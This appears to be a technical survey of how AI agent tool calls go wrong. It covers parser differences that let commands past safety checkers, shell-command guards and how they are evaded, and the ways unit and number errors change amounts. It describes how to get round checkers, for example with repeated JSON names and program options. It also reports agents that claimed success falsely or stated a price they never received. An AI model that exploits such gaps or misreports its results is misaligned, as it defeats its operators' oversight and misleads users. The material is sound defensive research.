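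A checker could parse the inner text too, but it would need a way to identify which strings contain JSON. The survey found 24 tools on six servers with descriptions that specified JSON text. None had this information in its schema, where a program could have found it.

The outer call is usually well formed, but that doesn't guarantee that JSON inside its string arguments is too. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested ten models with documents containing irregular JSON. In the 195 trials where they could check a model's raw output for repeated names, they found none in the call itself. But when they asked the models to copy a settings object exactly into a string argument, the models preserved a repeated name in 81 of 86 calls. A user who asks for an exact copy would want this, but it means that the inner text can be as irregular as its source.

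### Repairs that fell short

The obvious repair is to fix the parser that behaves oddly, as the developers of the official MCP SDK for Go tried to do in early 2026. Their SDK used Go's original JSON library, so it ignored letter case in protocol field names. OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) warned that a policy program looking for exact names might miss messages that the SDK accepted. The Python and TypeScript SDKs would have rejected the same messages. Version 1.3.1 of the Go SDK fixed the fault by switching to a JSON library that respected letter case.

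A second advisory, OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), followed three weeks later. The replacement library also treated certain different names as the same, and in combination with repeated names this could override the intended message. Version 1.4.1 of the SDK moved to a corrected release of the library. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec had reported both faults. The first repair removed the original fault but introduced a new difference between how the SDK and other programs read JSON.

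Go now has a second version of its JSON library, which rejects repeated names and respects letter case. In the November study, this version rejected all 22 name inputs when it was also set to reject unknown fields. A developer writing a new checker or executor in Go has good reason to use it. But Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* says programs can keep using the old library indefinitely, so both sets of rules will remain in use. Strict parsing also can't determine what a missing optional field means.

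Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested more general defenses with 7,412 generated inputs. In one arrangement, the checker kept the first copy of a repeated name, while the executor used Python's standard parser, which keeps the last by default. With no defense, 361 of the inputs caused the executor to take an action the checker had not approved.

Strict schema validation reduced this number only to 352. Most of the harmful inputs satisfied the schema, so they passed validation. Validation also didn't affect how the executor interpreted the input, because the executor parsed the original text separately.

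A second defense parsed each call with two different parsers and rejected it if they disagreed. This worked against some inputs, but the outcome depended on the choice of parsers. If both handled an odd name the same way, the call went through even when the executor handled that name differently. Adding the executor's own parser to the comparison helps only until someone replaces or updates that parser. The comparison also did not help a checker that searched the unparsed text for forbidden words, because JSON can write the same character in several ways. Searching the parsed value instead fixes this problem.

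The third defense parsed the call once at the checker but then forwarded the original bytes, as gateways that inspect calls can do. All 361 inputs still succeeded, because the executor parsed the original text again and the checker's parse had no effect on what ran.

### Parsing each call once

The design that held in the study removes the second interpretation of the original text. It works as follows:

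1. One parser turns the original text into an object. It also parses any argument that the operator has marked as JSON text.
2. The same component discards every field that the approved schema doesn't declare, including fields inside other fields, and fills in the schema's defaults.
3. The checker makes its decision about the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that object, and the log records it.

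If the checker and the executor are parts of one program, the checker can pass the object directly to the executor. The bakery and the mill are on different computers, so the bakery has to send text, and the mill has to parse it. This second parse is safe only if the mill's parser can interpret the new text in only one way. The bakery therefore writes the approved object in a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each call.

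Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such a form. It removes optional whitespace, sorts the names, and gives each string and number one spelling, so 50, 50.0 and 5e1 all become 50. The corrected order for flour would look like this:

```json
{"item":"bread flour","quantity":20,"supplier":"Northgate Mill","unit":"kg"}
```

The scheme accepts only data that follows the I-JSON rules, so an object in this form can't contain a repeated name. Its main purpose is to produce a stable text for digital signatures, but the result is still ordinary JSON, which any parser can read.

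The sequence of steps matters because if the bakery and the mill each parsed the original text and then converted it to canonical form, they could produce two different canonical orders, one for 50 kg and one for 20 kg. The conversion also doesn't change letter case or add default values, so the bakery has to settle both before it writes the canonical text.

The text then needs protection on its way to the executor. In the study's design, the checker seals each call together with its ID, using a secret key that it shares with the executor. The executor verifies the seal before parsing anything and runs the call only under that ID. The seal includes the ID because a program that confuses two calls from the same response could otherwise apply one call's approval to the other. In 10 of 18 test runs with confused IDs, a call that the checker had denied ran anyway. With the full design, it never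 ran. The executor seals its results in the same way, so that the model doesn't receive the result of one call as the answer to another.

Logging the object that runs captures information that the usual records omit. In Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's staged attacks, the log contained only the checker's version of the call, so anyone reviewing it later would have found nothing wrong. For systems that still parse twice, they suggest recording both what the checker approved and what the executor received. This can't prevent a wrong action, but it lets reviewers see the difference afterwards.

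None of the 7,412 inputs got past the shared parse on any of the six pairs of checker and executor. On the Python pair, only 361 of them had a harmful effect without a defense, so the drop from 361 to zero is the more informative result there. The design also let through all 1,120 ordinary calls that the commercial models had produced, filling in a missing default in 200 of them. Removing individual parts of the design let attacks succeed again. When it no longer removed undeclared fields, 48 inputs got through on one Go library, and when it no longer parsed inner JSON text, as many as 148 did. Without the seal, calls altered in transit worked on five of the six executors.

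The shared parse and the seal have limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. The parse doesn't check types, so a separate validator must reject a quantity of "fifty". It doesn't follow the schema keywords that offer a choice between alternative sets of fields. It parses inner JSON only in arguments the operator has marked. None of the surveyed schemas had such marks, so someone would have to read the tools' descriptions and add them by hand. The seal doesn't protect against anyone who holds the key. Unless the executor keeps a record of the orders it has carried out, someone could also resend an approved order unchanged within the permitted time, and the bakery could receive its flour twice.

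The design also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the executor. The bakery can parse its own calls once and send them in canonical form, but it can't make the mill verify a seal or refuse calls that arrive without one. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz therefore recommend that MCP itself require every set of arguments to have a single valid reading, reject repeated names, and give schemas a standard way to mark strings that contain JSON.

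## Free text inside a typed field

Parsing each call only once settles what its JSON means, but a field may hold text in another language. A field that the schema declares only as `"type": "string"` accepts any text, and the program behind the tool may treat that text as a database query, a file path or a command. Each of these has its own grammar, which the schema doesn't describe.

Suppose the bakery's agent can look up ingredients with an action whose only argument is a condition in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. It wants to know whether flour or sugar is running low:

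```json
{
  "name": "find_stock",
  "arguments": {
    "filter": "item = 'flour' OR item = 'sugar' AND kg < 20"
  }
}
```

SQL applies AND before OR, so the database returns the flour regardless of quantity, but the sugar only if there is less than 20 kg. The JSON is valid and the call satisfies the schema. The condition has only one meaning in SQL, but not the one the agent needed. A checker would have to parse the SQL to detect the error.

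File names also have their own rules. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues gave a file-system server on Windows a file name containing a colon. Windows treats the text after a colon as the name of a hidden second part of the file, so the server stored the content there and reported success. A bakery agent that saved a list as "orders 6:30" would leave an apparently empty file named "orders 6".

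Some tools take whole programs as arguments. *ToFu* (2026), a study of security testing for agent tools, includes tools that run Python or AppleScript from a string. Its detectors do not flag such a tool for running the code it receives, because that is the tool's documented purpose.

### What happens to a shell command

The most powerful field of this kind takes a shell command. A shell is a program that reads a line of text and starts other programs. An agent could find the bakery's rye orders with this command:

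```
grep rye orders/*.txt
```

The shell splits the line at the spaces, replaces `orders/*.txt` with the names of the matching files, and starts grep, a search program, with the resulting list of arguments. Grep then treats any argument that starts with a hyphen as an option that changes what it does, the first remaining argument as the word to look for, and the rest as files to search.

To judge the command, a checker has to predict what both the shell and grep will do. The checkers in coding agents typically parse the text, compare the commands they find with lists of allowed and forbidden ones, and, if the result is acceptable, pass the original text to the shell, which parses it again. The same arrangement failed for JSON, and the shell's language is much more complicated. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public security advisories about ways around such checks between July 2025 and October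 2026, including 113 for OpenClaw.

ParseGap tests whether a checker's approval matches what a command does. It gives the same text to an agent's unmodified checker and to the Bash shell in an isolated container with no network. Monitors record which programs start and which files change. A case counts against the checker only if the checker approved the command and the command had an effect that a written policy forbids, such as changing a file when the policy allows only reading. Comparing two parsers would be a weaker test, because they can produce different results for a command that does nothing and the same result for one that does harm.

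Li tested eight coding agents, and every checker approved some commands whose effects broke the policy. Most of the test commands came from past advisories, attack templates or automatic mutation, so the results don't show how often agents write such commands in ordinary work. They do show where approval and effect part:

- **The parse.** Two of the agents used the same open-source parser. On certain input, it treated a second command as part of the first command's arguments, so the rules that should have stopped the second command never applied to it.
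- **The program's own options.** The checker and the shell can agree on every word and the approval can still be wrong. Some programs that people mainly use for reading files can also write a file or start another program, depending on their arguments. One agent had hand-written guards for 15 programs and still missed cases of this kind.
- **The sandbox setting.** A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a running program, such as a ban on writing files. In one agent, a command that matched an allow rule also ran outside the sandbox. With the read-only sandbox on, none of the commands that Li tried in it made a lasting change to a file. A developer who added a rule for harmless programs therefore removed the protection that would have contained a harmful use of them.

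Li reported the newly found defects to the vendors and the parser's maintainers in November 2026 and withheld the details needed to reproduce the ones not yet fixed.

### Compiling the command once

Li's repair, ShellPlan, replaces the shell with a program that parses the command once and runs what it parsed:

1. A compiler turns the text into a typed plan. For the rye search, the plan contains the program grep, the word "rye", a file pattern and no files to write. The compiler accepts only a strict subset of Bash.
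2. ShellPlan checks that the policy allows each program in the plan. For 20 common programs, it also compares the options and the number of arguments with a list of permitted forms.
3. It fills in variables and file patterns, then checks the finished arguments again, because an expanded pattern can add arguments that were not in the text.
4. It asks the operating system to start each program directly with that list of arguments. No shell receives the text.

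A command that doesn't fit the subset or the permitted forms goes to a person. ShellPlan never changes the sandbox, so its approval of a command can't turn the sandbox off.

A better parser could not replace the lists of permitted forms. Without them, an early version of ShellPlan let through 32 of 55 test cases that relied on programs' own options. A list of permitted forms is also safer than a list of forbidden ones because it rejects options the developer has never heard of.

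The finished version of ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 harmful cases in Li's test suites. In a separate benchmark, ten models each worked on nine attack tasks. The attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs with no guard and in none with ShellPlan, which added a median delay of 1.28 milliseconds per task. These results are impressive, but Li wrote both the defence and much of the test material, and both results come from a version that had already been repaired after audits of two earlier versions found 14 security faults. The last audit still found an edge case in the mode that lets an agent write files.

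ShellPlan also blocks some legitimate work that it doesn't recognize. Across the ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 benign tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without a guard. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks either way. The four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 benign tasks to 18, apparently because they were worse at finding another way after a refusal. The benchmark was harsh because four of the ten benign tasks called for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and nobody was available to approve the commands it escalated. With a person present, more tasks would succeed, but each escalation would take some of that person's time.

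Recorded agent sessions give a better idea of how often that would happen. In one set, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another, it admitted none of 108, because every command began by changing to a different folder, which ShellPlan didn't support. Folder changes and one unlisted program for numbering lines caused 198 of the 221 escalations, so two small additions to ShellPlan would remove most of them.

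ShellPlan also has to behave as Bash would, because the model writes its commands for Bash. Its output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons from the recorded sessions. In a larger collection of commands, Li found one where an inner command received nothing when it should have received text from the previous program. The command did no harm, but an agent could act on the incomplete answer.

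### What the proofs assume

Li proves two properties of ShellPlan. First, no part of the command's text reaches a shell, and ShellPlan itself starts only the approved programs and a few fixed read-only checks. The second property, which depends on two assumptions, limits which files the approved programs can change and which other programs they can start.

ShellPlan makes two assumptions. The first is that the computer outside the agent's workspace is trustworthy, including its installed programs, its settings and the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits. An attacker may control only the files in the workspace and the text the agent reads. The second is that each listed program behaves as its list of permitted forms implies. Li tested part of this by checking 1,213 options for disagreements between a program and its list over whether the option takes a value. Li found nine mismatches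 in the first round and none in the final one.

The second proof doesn't cover programs that a developer allows without such a list. In one trial, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects beyond the read-only policy. All 44 were authorized runs of pytest, which runs a project's own tests and so can do whatever those tests are written to do. The threat model also leaves out secrecy, so an approved command might still read a private file outside the workspace.

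### Scoring the command instead

ShellPlan escalates whatever it can't interpret. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take a different position, which is to estimate how dangerous a command looks and to call on a language model when the estimate is unclear. CARE first normalizes the text, for example by undoing encodings and removing layers that only start another shell. It then gives the result four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

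```
score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

The "action" score reflects what kind of program the command runs, and the "path" score reflects which files it touches and whether it writes to them. The "pattern" score reflects whether the command resembles a known attack, and the "structure" score reflects how suspicious its grammar is. CARE allows a command with a total score below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. It sends those in between to a model unless one piece of evidence is strong enough to justify blocking. In an example from the paper, a command that would have planted a program to run later scored 0.6 for action and 0 for everything else. Its total was 0.18, so CARE sent it to the model, which correctly rejected it.

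On a test set of 549 commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. It consulted the model for only 23 commands, which kept the average delay to 2.32 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous commands, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. They describe this as partial risk reduction, to be used alongside a sandbox.

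Having a model judge the doubtful cases doesn't always improve the result. In another test, a model wrote 600 commands in response to prompts that asked for attacks, and the researchers ran the commands in a sandbox. Without a guard, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE's scores alone cut this to 37.3%, but letting the model decide the doubtful cases raised it to 52.5%. The same model wrote and judged the commands, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains the higher rate. Where caution matters most, they recommend using CARE without a model.

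CARE interferes much less with ordinary work than ShellPlan does. On 300 benign tasks, it refused one command, and agents solved 57.0% of the tasks with it and 57.3% without a guard. The two studies used different tests, so their figures don't show which tool is better. But the shell still parses the command separately after CARE approves it, whereas ShellPlan leaves no second parse to exploit. For an agent that reads text from strangers and can damage something valuable, ShellPlan's refusals are probably worth the trouble. CARE suits a system where a sandbox already limits the damage and interruptions are a serious problem.

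### Commands that change on the way

A command can also go wrong without an attacker or an error in the model's text. Several pieces of software may quote, unquote or reparse it before it reaches the program that acts on it. Yang and colleagues measured how often this alters the command. They collected 47,828 shell calls that six developers' coding agents had made on Windows over 11 weeks, then replayed them along the same route to a harmless program that reported what it received.

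About a quarter of the calls contained something the route might damage, such as several lines of text, quotation marks or backslashes. Of these 11,982 vulnerable calls, 10.0% arrived as a different command, or about 2.5% of all calls. The rate was 12.0% for the vulnerable calls that went through Claude Code's Bash tool, where the usual fault was that two backslashes became one. This matters in a search pattern, where two backslashes stand for an actual backslash and one changes the meaning of the next character. Of 663 calls with this fault, 535 ran without a reported error.

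The cause was the software that launched the commands. On Linux, where the agents passed the whole command to the shell as one argument, a further 161,214 calls all arrived intact. Other ways of launching a command cause trouble on Linux too. In *QuoteBench* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues ran commands from eight model configurations both directly and through an extra shell that put each command in double quotation marks without escaping it. The extra shell lowered the success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points, and escaping the commands correctly removed the whole loss.

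When a changed command does produce an error, the agent tends to assume its own text was wrong. Yang and colleagues found 426 calls that failed with a parsing error, and in 306 of them the model had written a valid command. In another test, 13 models had to save project changes with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs the model reported success anyway.

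Yang and colleagues' software, INTACT, keeps the command unchanged by passing it through a route that the faulty component doesn't parse, for example by writing it to a file and having the shell run the file. If no such route exists, INTACT refuses the call and explains why. In the company's sessions, it rerouted all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed and added about 4 milliseconds to each call it handled. Adding more quotation marks would only have moved the problem to the next parser, and showing the models the command that had arrived didn't significantly help them.

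### Replacing the text with separate arguments

The simplest remedy is to remove the second language from the field. The bakery's developer could replace the SQL condition with a list of items and a number:

```json
{
  "name": "find_stock",
  "arguments": {
    "items": ["flour", "sugar"],
    "below_kg": 20
  }
}
```

The limit now clearly applies to both items. The tool's code writes the SQL and passes the agent's values to the database separately, as data, so an apostrophe in an item's name can't end the query early. The rye search could likewise become an action with fields for the word and the folder. The developer should then search with a library function instead of grep, because grep would treat a word that begins with a hyphen as an option.

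Even when a request is split into separate fields, the components that produce it must use each field in the same way. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a checker that can receive an operation, full file paths and typed arguments directly, without parsing shell text. During development, two components that produced these requests used one field for different purposes, so the checker gave opposite decisions on the same request depending on which component sent it.

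Typed fields don't ensure that the model fills them in correctly. In a small trial for *QuoteBench*, Li and colleagues had two models each do 18 tasks with structured operations instead of shell commands. The models passed 25 of 36 attempts, compared with 35 of 36 using ordinary Bash. Their most common error was to copy the marks showing where the required text began and ended into the text itself.

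The larger loss is flexibility. With the SQL field, the agent could query for ingredients that had fallen by half since last week. With the typed version, it can't run that query until the developer adds a field for it. A single shell command can also combine programs that search, sort and count, while typed tools usually need a separate call for each step.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had only typed tools, using two models and two sets of office tasks. On tasks from a simulated software company, the shell agents scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, they scored 5 to 7 points higher. The shell agents also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Part of the larger gap may come from the design of the typed tools, since the software company had none and the researchers had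 to design 60.

Mak and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the model writes a short program that can call only the typed tools. The compromise used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time, but generally scored no better and always scored below the shell. They recommend the shell where an organization can isolate whatever the agent runs, and the compromise where security rules require a fixed list of actions. The bakery's purchasing agent needs only a handful of actions and can spend the owner's money, so there is little reason to give it a shell. There is much more reason to give one to a programmer's agent, because its next task may need an unforeseen combination of programs.

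## How a number comes to mean the wrong amount

The bakery's `buy` action has a separate field for the amount, declared as `"type": "number"`. This excludes words and shell commands but allows 5, 50 and 50,000, any of which can be the wrong amount. Usually the amount is wrong because the model and the tool are counting different things, but sometimes it is because the programs between them read or store the digits differently.

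### Counting in the wrong unit

In one item of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, a user orders groceries that include "a five pound bag of rice". The tool takes a list of items and a second list, described as the quantity of each item. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, entered 5 for the rice, ordering five bags instead of one. The mistake multiplies the order by the number in the bag's weight, so an order for 25 kg sacks of flour would be 25 times too large.

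Packs and pieces cause the same trouble. The bakery's schema allows the unit "piece", which works for eggs until a supplier sells them in trays of 30. If the agent orders 60 pieces and the supplier's software counts each tray as a piece, 1,800 eggs arrive.

Many payment systems count in a currency's smallest unit, so they write $42 as 4200. An agent that sends 4200 to a refund tool that expects dollars will refund $4,200. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a developer's blog post, gives this example and adds that the yen has no smaller unit. An agent that always multiplies by 100 would therefore charge a customer paying in yen 100 times too much. The post argues that a model tends to follow the convention most common in its training data, but a particular tool may use a different one. This is plausible, but the post has no measurements of how often it happens.

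An agent can also enter an unconverted amount after working out that a conversion is needed. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) includes the full record of an agent that had to set a budget of 20,000 RMB (Chinese yuan) with a tool that takes US dollars. The agent planned to convert the sum and then use the result. But it wrote the conversion call and the budget call in the same step, before it had the result, and put 20000 in the dollar field. The conversion came back as $2,857.14, so the budget was seven times too large. The agent noticed and corrected the error in the next step, but any purchase made before then would have been subject to the inflated limit.

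Most errors don't get corrected like this. Li and Cai had another model judge ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks, and by its count the agent later corrected only about 19% of its erroneous steps. The agent that fixed its budget later made a different mistake with money. The user asked for a flight for no more than $2,500. The booking call had no argument for a price, and the tool's reply didn't include a price, but the agent told the user that the cost was within the allowed range.

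For other currencies, the error depends on the exchange rate. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), a study of how models cope with different units and currencies, lists about 1,149 South Korean won, 1.34 Australian dollars or 0.30 Kuwaiti dinars to the US dollar. With those rates, the errors come out as follows:

| The tool counts in | The agent enters a number of | Result |
|---|---|---|
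| Five-pound bags | Pounds | 5 times too much |
| Trays of 30 eggs | Eggs | 30 times too much |
| Kilograms | Grams | 1,000 times too much |
| Seconds | Milliseconds | 1,000 times too long |
| US dollars | Cents | 100 times too much |
| US dollars | Chinese yuan | 7 times too much |
| US dollars | South Korean won | 1,149 times too much |
| US dollars | Australian dollars | 1.34 times too much |
| US dollars | Kuwaiti dinars | 30% of the right amount |

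The reverse mistake makes the amount too small. An agent that enters 42, meaning dollars, where the tool expects cents refunds 42 cents instead of $42.

The largest errors in the table are the easiest to notice. A price in won entered as dollars looks absurd, while an Australian price entered as US dollars is 34% too high but looks plausible. Both accidents that tianpan.co cites as precedents involved modest factors. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program output figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds, a factor of about 4.4. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel in flight after a mix-up between pounds and kilograms, a factor of 2.2.

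Some conventions shift a number instead of scaling it. Another test item in Diao and colleagues' collection asks about France in the 17th century. The tool numbers the 1700s as 18, so the correct entry was 17, but Qwen3-4B entered 16.

### How the digits are written

A German mill might offer "1.500 kg" of flour, meaning one and a half tonnes. In JSON, a point is always a decimal point, so 1.500 is the number 1.5. An agent that copies the figure from the mill's price list into the quantity field orders a thousandth of the right amount. An agent that applies the German convention to an English list makes the opposite mistake, ordering 1,500 kg of yeast instead of 1.5 kg. "1.500,00" must be fifteen hundred and "1.50" must be one and a half, but "1.500" could be either, so an agent can't tell from the digits alone.

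In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 336 arithmetic problems in six national number formats. When the models could answer in any format, most did well, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly whenever the numbers had separators. When they had to answer in the format of the question, accuracy was lowest for the German style, which swaps the point and comma. Telling the models which mark was which hardly helped, but two worked examples raised performance by 20% to 60%. The researchers suggest that models have often seen digits grouped by points in internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

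An agent that fills in a JSON field reads a number in a foreign format and writes it in a plain one, which is closer to the easier version of this test. But the test problems could contain clues that a price list lacks. In 922.436,38 + 4.359, the first number uses a period to separate thousands, so the second means 4359.

Reddy and colleagues also had the models convert numbers from 20 other scripts into ordinary digits, which an agent must do before it can write them in JSON. Three of the four models averaged about 90% accuracy. Most of the failures were in rare scripts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro converted only 37% of the Chinese numerals correctly.

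Leading zeros can also change a number's value. C and several later languages treat a number that starts with zero as octal (base 8), so 010 means 8 and 0100 means 64. JSON forbids leading zeros, and a strict parser rejects 010. But it accepts the string "010", whose value then depends on the program that converts it. Python's `int` function returns 10, while arithmetic in the Bash shell gives 8. In YAML, a common format for settings files, 010 is 8 under version 1.1 and 10 under version 1.2. If the bakery's stock system pads its numbers with zeros, an order for 0100 kg could become an order for 64 kg.

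JSON allows exponents, so 1e3 is a valid way to write 1,000. Recent versions of JSON Schema count it as an integer because its value has no fractional part. The code behind the tool may handle it differently. Go returns an error instead of storing 1e3 in an integer field, while JavaScript's `parseInt` function stops reading "1e3" at the letter and returns 1 without an error.

### Numbers too large to store

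JSON sets no limit on the size of a number, but many programs that read it do. JavaScript and many JSON parsers store numbers as 64-bit floating-point values (doubles), which hold 53 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2^53, or 9007199254740992, fits exactly. The next one, 9007199254740993, needs 54 digits. It lies halfway between two doubles, and the standard rounding rule picks the lower one, 9007199254740992. Python's standard parser keeps every digit, so a checker in Python and an executor in JavaScript would end up with different numbers.

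The lost digit matters for long account numbers, where it may identify a different customer, and for cryptocurrency, but not for ordinary orders, whose quantities stay far below 2^53 (about nine quadrillion). Contracts on Ethereum, the largest network for programs that handle cryptocurrency, work in whole numbers and count most tokens in units of 10^-18. One token is therefore 10^18 units, and anything above about 0.009 of a token exceeds 2^53. Around 1.5 tokens, neighboring doubles are 256 units apart, so rounding can change an amount by up to 128 units. That difference is worth practically nothing, but if an agent tries to transfer its whole balance and the amount rounds up, the transfer fails because the amount exceeds the balance.

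Using the wrong number of decimal places can cause a much larger error. The dollar token USDC has 6 decimal places instead of the usual 18, so 1,000 USDC is 10^9 units. An agent that assumed 18 would write 10^21, a trillion times too much. The contract would reject that transfer because nobody owns so many tokens. But an agent can also approve another party to spend its tokens, and the approved amount can usually exceed the balance. Even a transfer within the balance can be far too large, as when an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger far more tokens than intended.

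In *Intent2Tx*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 models, including GPT-5.2 Codex, turn requests, such as swapping 1,000 USDC, into Ethereum calls. In the required format, the ether sent with a call is a decimal number of ether, while token amounts inside the call are whole numbers of the token's smallest unit. They ran the calls on a copy of the network and compared the resulting balances with those from the original transactions. Well-formed calls often failed to have the intended effect, though these failures include calls to the wrong contract or function as well as wrong amounts. One of the benchmark's partial scores gives a parameter 0.7 out of 1 for having the right name and type, even if its value is a trillion times too large. A separate pass-or-fail measure also requires the right value.

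Whole-number types can fail more abruptly than doubles. If the bakery's accounts store each order's total in cents as a signed 32-bit integer, which holds values up to 2,147,483,647, the largest possible total is $21,474,836.47. In Java, adding one more cent wraps the total to minus $21,474,836.48, which would satisfy a rule that orders must stay below $500. Python avoids this because its integers grow as needed. Since version 0.8, Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has by default cancelled any transaction that overflows.

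Doubles can't wrap around, but they can become infinite. The largest finite double is about 1.8 × 10^308, and many parsers convert anything much larger to infinity. An upper limit still works, because infinity exceeds every limit. It may not work against NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects orders above 100 kg doesn't reject NaN. Accepting only orders of at most 100 kg fixes this.

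### Negative and special values

An agent can order minus 50 kg of flour to lower its recorded spending only if nobody has set a minimum quantity. In a payment tool, the same omission can reverse a payment. If the tool subtracts the amount from the payer's balance and adds it to the recipient's, a payment of minus $100 moves $100 from the recipient to the payer.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey with some new experiments, reports that when a subtraction has a negative answer, models often give the right digits without the minus sign. Suppose a bakery needs 30 kg of sugar and already has 50 kg. Subtracting gives −20, so its ordering agent should order nothing. If the agent drops the sign, it orders another 20 kg.

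Software sometimes uses a number as a code for "no limit" instead of as an amount. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a query time limit of 0 means no limit, but for the number of connections a user may open, −1 means no limit and 0 means no connections. Suppose the bakery closes for August and the owner asks the agent to set its monthly spending limit at the mill to zero. If the mill's software uses 0 for "no limit", the agent removes the limit that the owner wanted to tighten. This mistake can't be expressed as an error factor, because the result is the opposite of the request.

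For Ethereum tokens, approving the largest possible amount, 2^256 − 1, by convention lets the other party spend without limit. In binary, that number is 256 ones, which is also how a computer stores −1 as a signed 256-bit integer. A program that reinterprets −1 as an unsigned approval amount would therefore grant unlimited permission.

### How well models handle quantities

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, September 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when only the form of a quantity changes. Atta-Duncan took 3,600 word problems with exact answers and rewrote their quantities in other forms, such as 3/4 of a liter for 0.75 liters or 200 centimeters for 2 meters, which brought the total to 8,600 prompts. The study tested five open-weight systems, namely Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral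 Small 4.

In the original form, the systems solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems. The share that they solved in every form was lower, at 84.8% to 98.1%. Not every problem suited every rewriting, so the rows below cover different sets of problems:

| Form of the quantities | Correct answers, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|
| Number words | 99.7% to 100% |
| Percentages | 91.4% to 98.8% |
| Fractions | 87.4% to 99.5% |
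| Scientific notation | 88.6% to 99.6% |
| Smaller units | 69.9% to 99.9% |

Mistral Small 4 scored the 69.9%, while the other four systems scored at least 97.1% with smaller units. Of Mistral's 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimeters each, and the total length must be given in meters. The model calculated 3,630 centimeters but then answered "3630 meters", which is 100 times too much. A schema that requires a number and a unit would accept this answer.

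Mistral's errors clustered in two of the four kinds of problem. It was right only 44% of the time when multiplying a length by a number of pieces, which is much like multiplying pack size by the number of packs. But the models tested were all small or mid-sized, open, and run in compressed form, and all except GPT-OSS had reasoning switched off. The other systems' scores show that the weakness isn't general even among models of this kind.

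The scores also depended on the parser, the program that read the answers. Atta-Duncan's original parser accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 x 10^4, and GPT-OSS was credited with solving 1.7% of the problems in scientific notation. When the parser accepted both forms, GPT-OSS scored 98.8%. An agent developer who saw only the first result might blame the model for a fault in the parser.

Atta-Duncan tested whether a developer could catch unit errors by asking the same question in several forms and comparing the answers. On 120 of the problems, 121 of the 122 disagreements were false alarms. The systems made very few errors on these problems, so there were few to catch.

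Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, investigated how models combine a number with its unit. They asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Write the two quantities as r₁u₁ and r₂u₂, where r is the number and u the unit, and let s(u) be the size of the unit in meters. The first quantity is larger if this margin is positive:

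```
margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)
```

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models did well when the margin was far from zero and much worse when it was close to zero. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict the preferences of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, when it compared metric lengths. In close comparisons, the exact margin explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Changing the model's internal representations of these cues shifted its answers in the expected direction.

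The model therefore seems to weigh the number against the unit instead of converting both quantities to the same scale. This works well enough to tell fifty tonnes from 50 kg but is less reliable for deciding whether 1,100 g exceeds a limit of 1.2 kg, so a small model would be a poor checker for orders near a limit. However, five of the seven models were not trained to follow instructions, and a model that writes out the conversion first may do better.

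*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on partly finished solutions to school mathematics problems. In some solutions, a correct step switched units, for example by giving a total jogging time as 14,400 seconds when the question asked for hours. The switch reduced the accuracy of even mid-sized models by more than 5%. With 100 problems per test, that is only a handful of extra errors. But agents are often in this position, because they continue from figures another tool has produced.

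Ni's experiments tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on elementary tasks such as adding, comparing and reformatting numbers. The models got 77% to 93% exactly right with numbers of ordinary length and 40% to 85% with longer ones. On the longer numbers, Gemini 3 scored 85% at its high reasoning setting and 63% at its minimal setting, which used about a twentieth as many tokens. None of the tasks tested units or tool calls.

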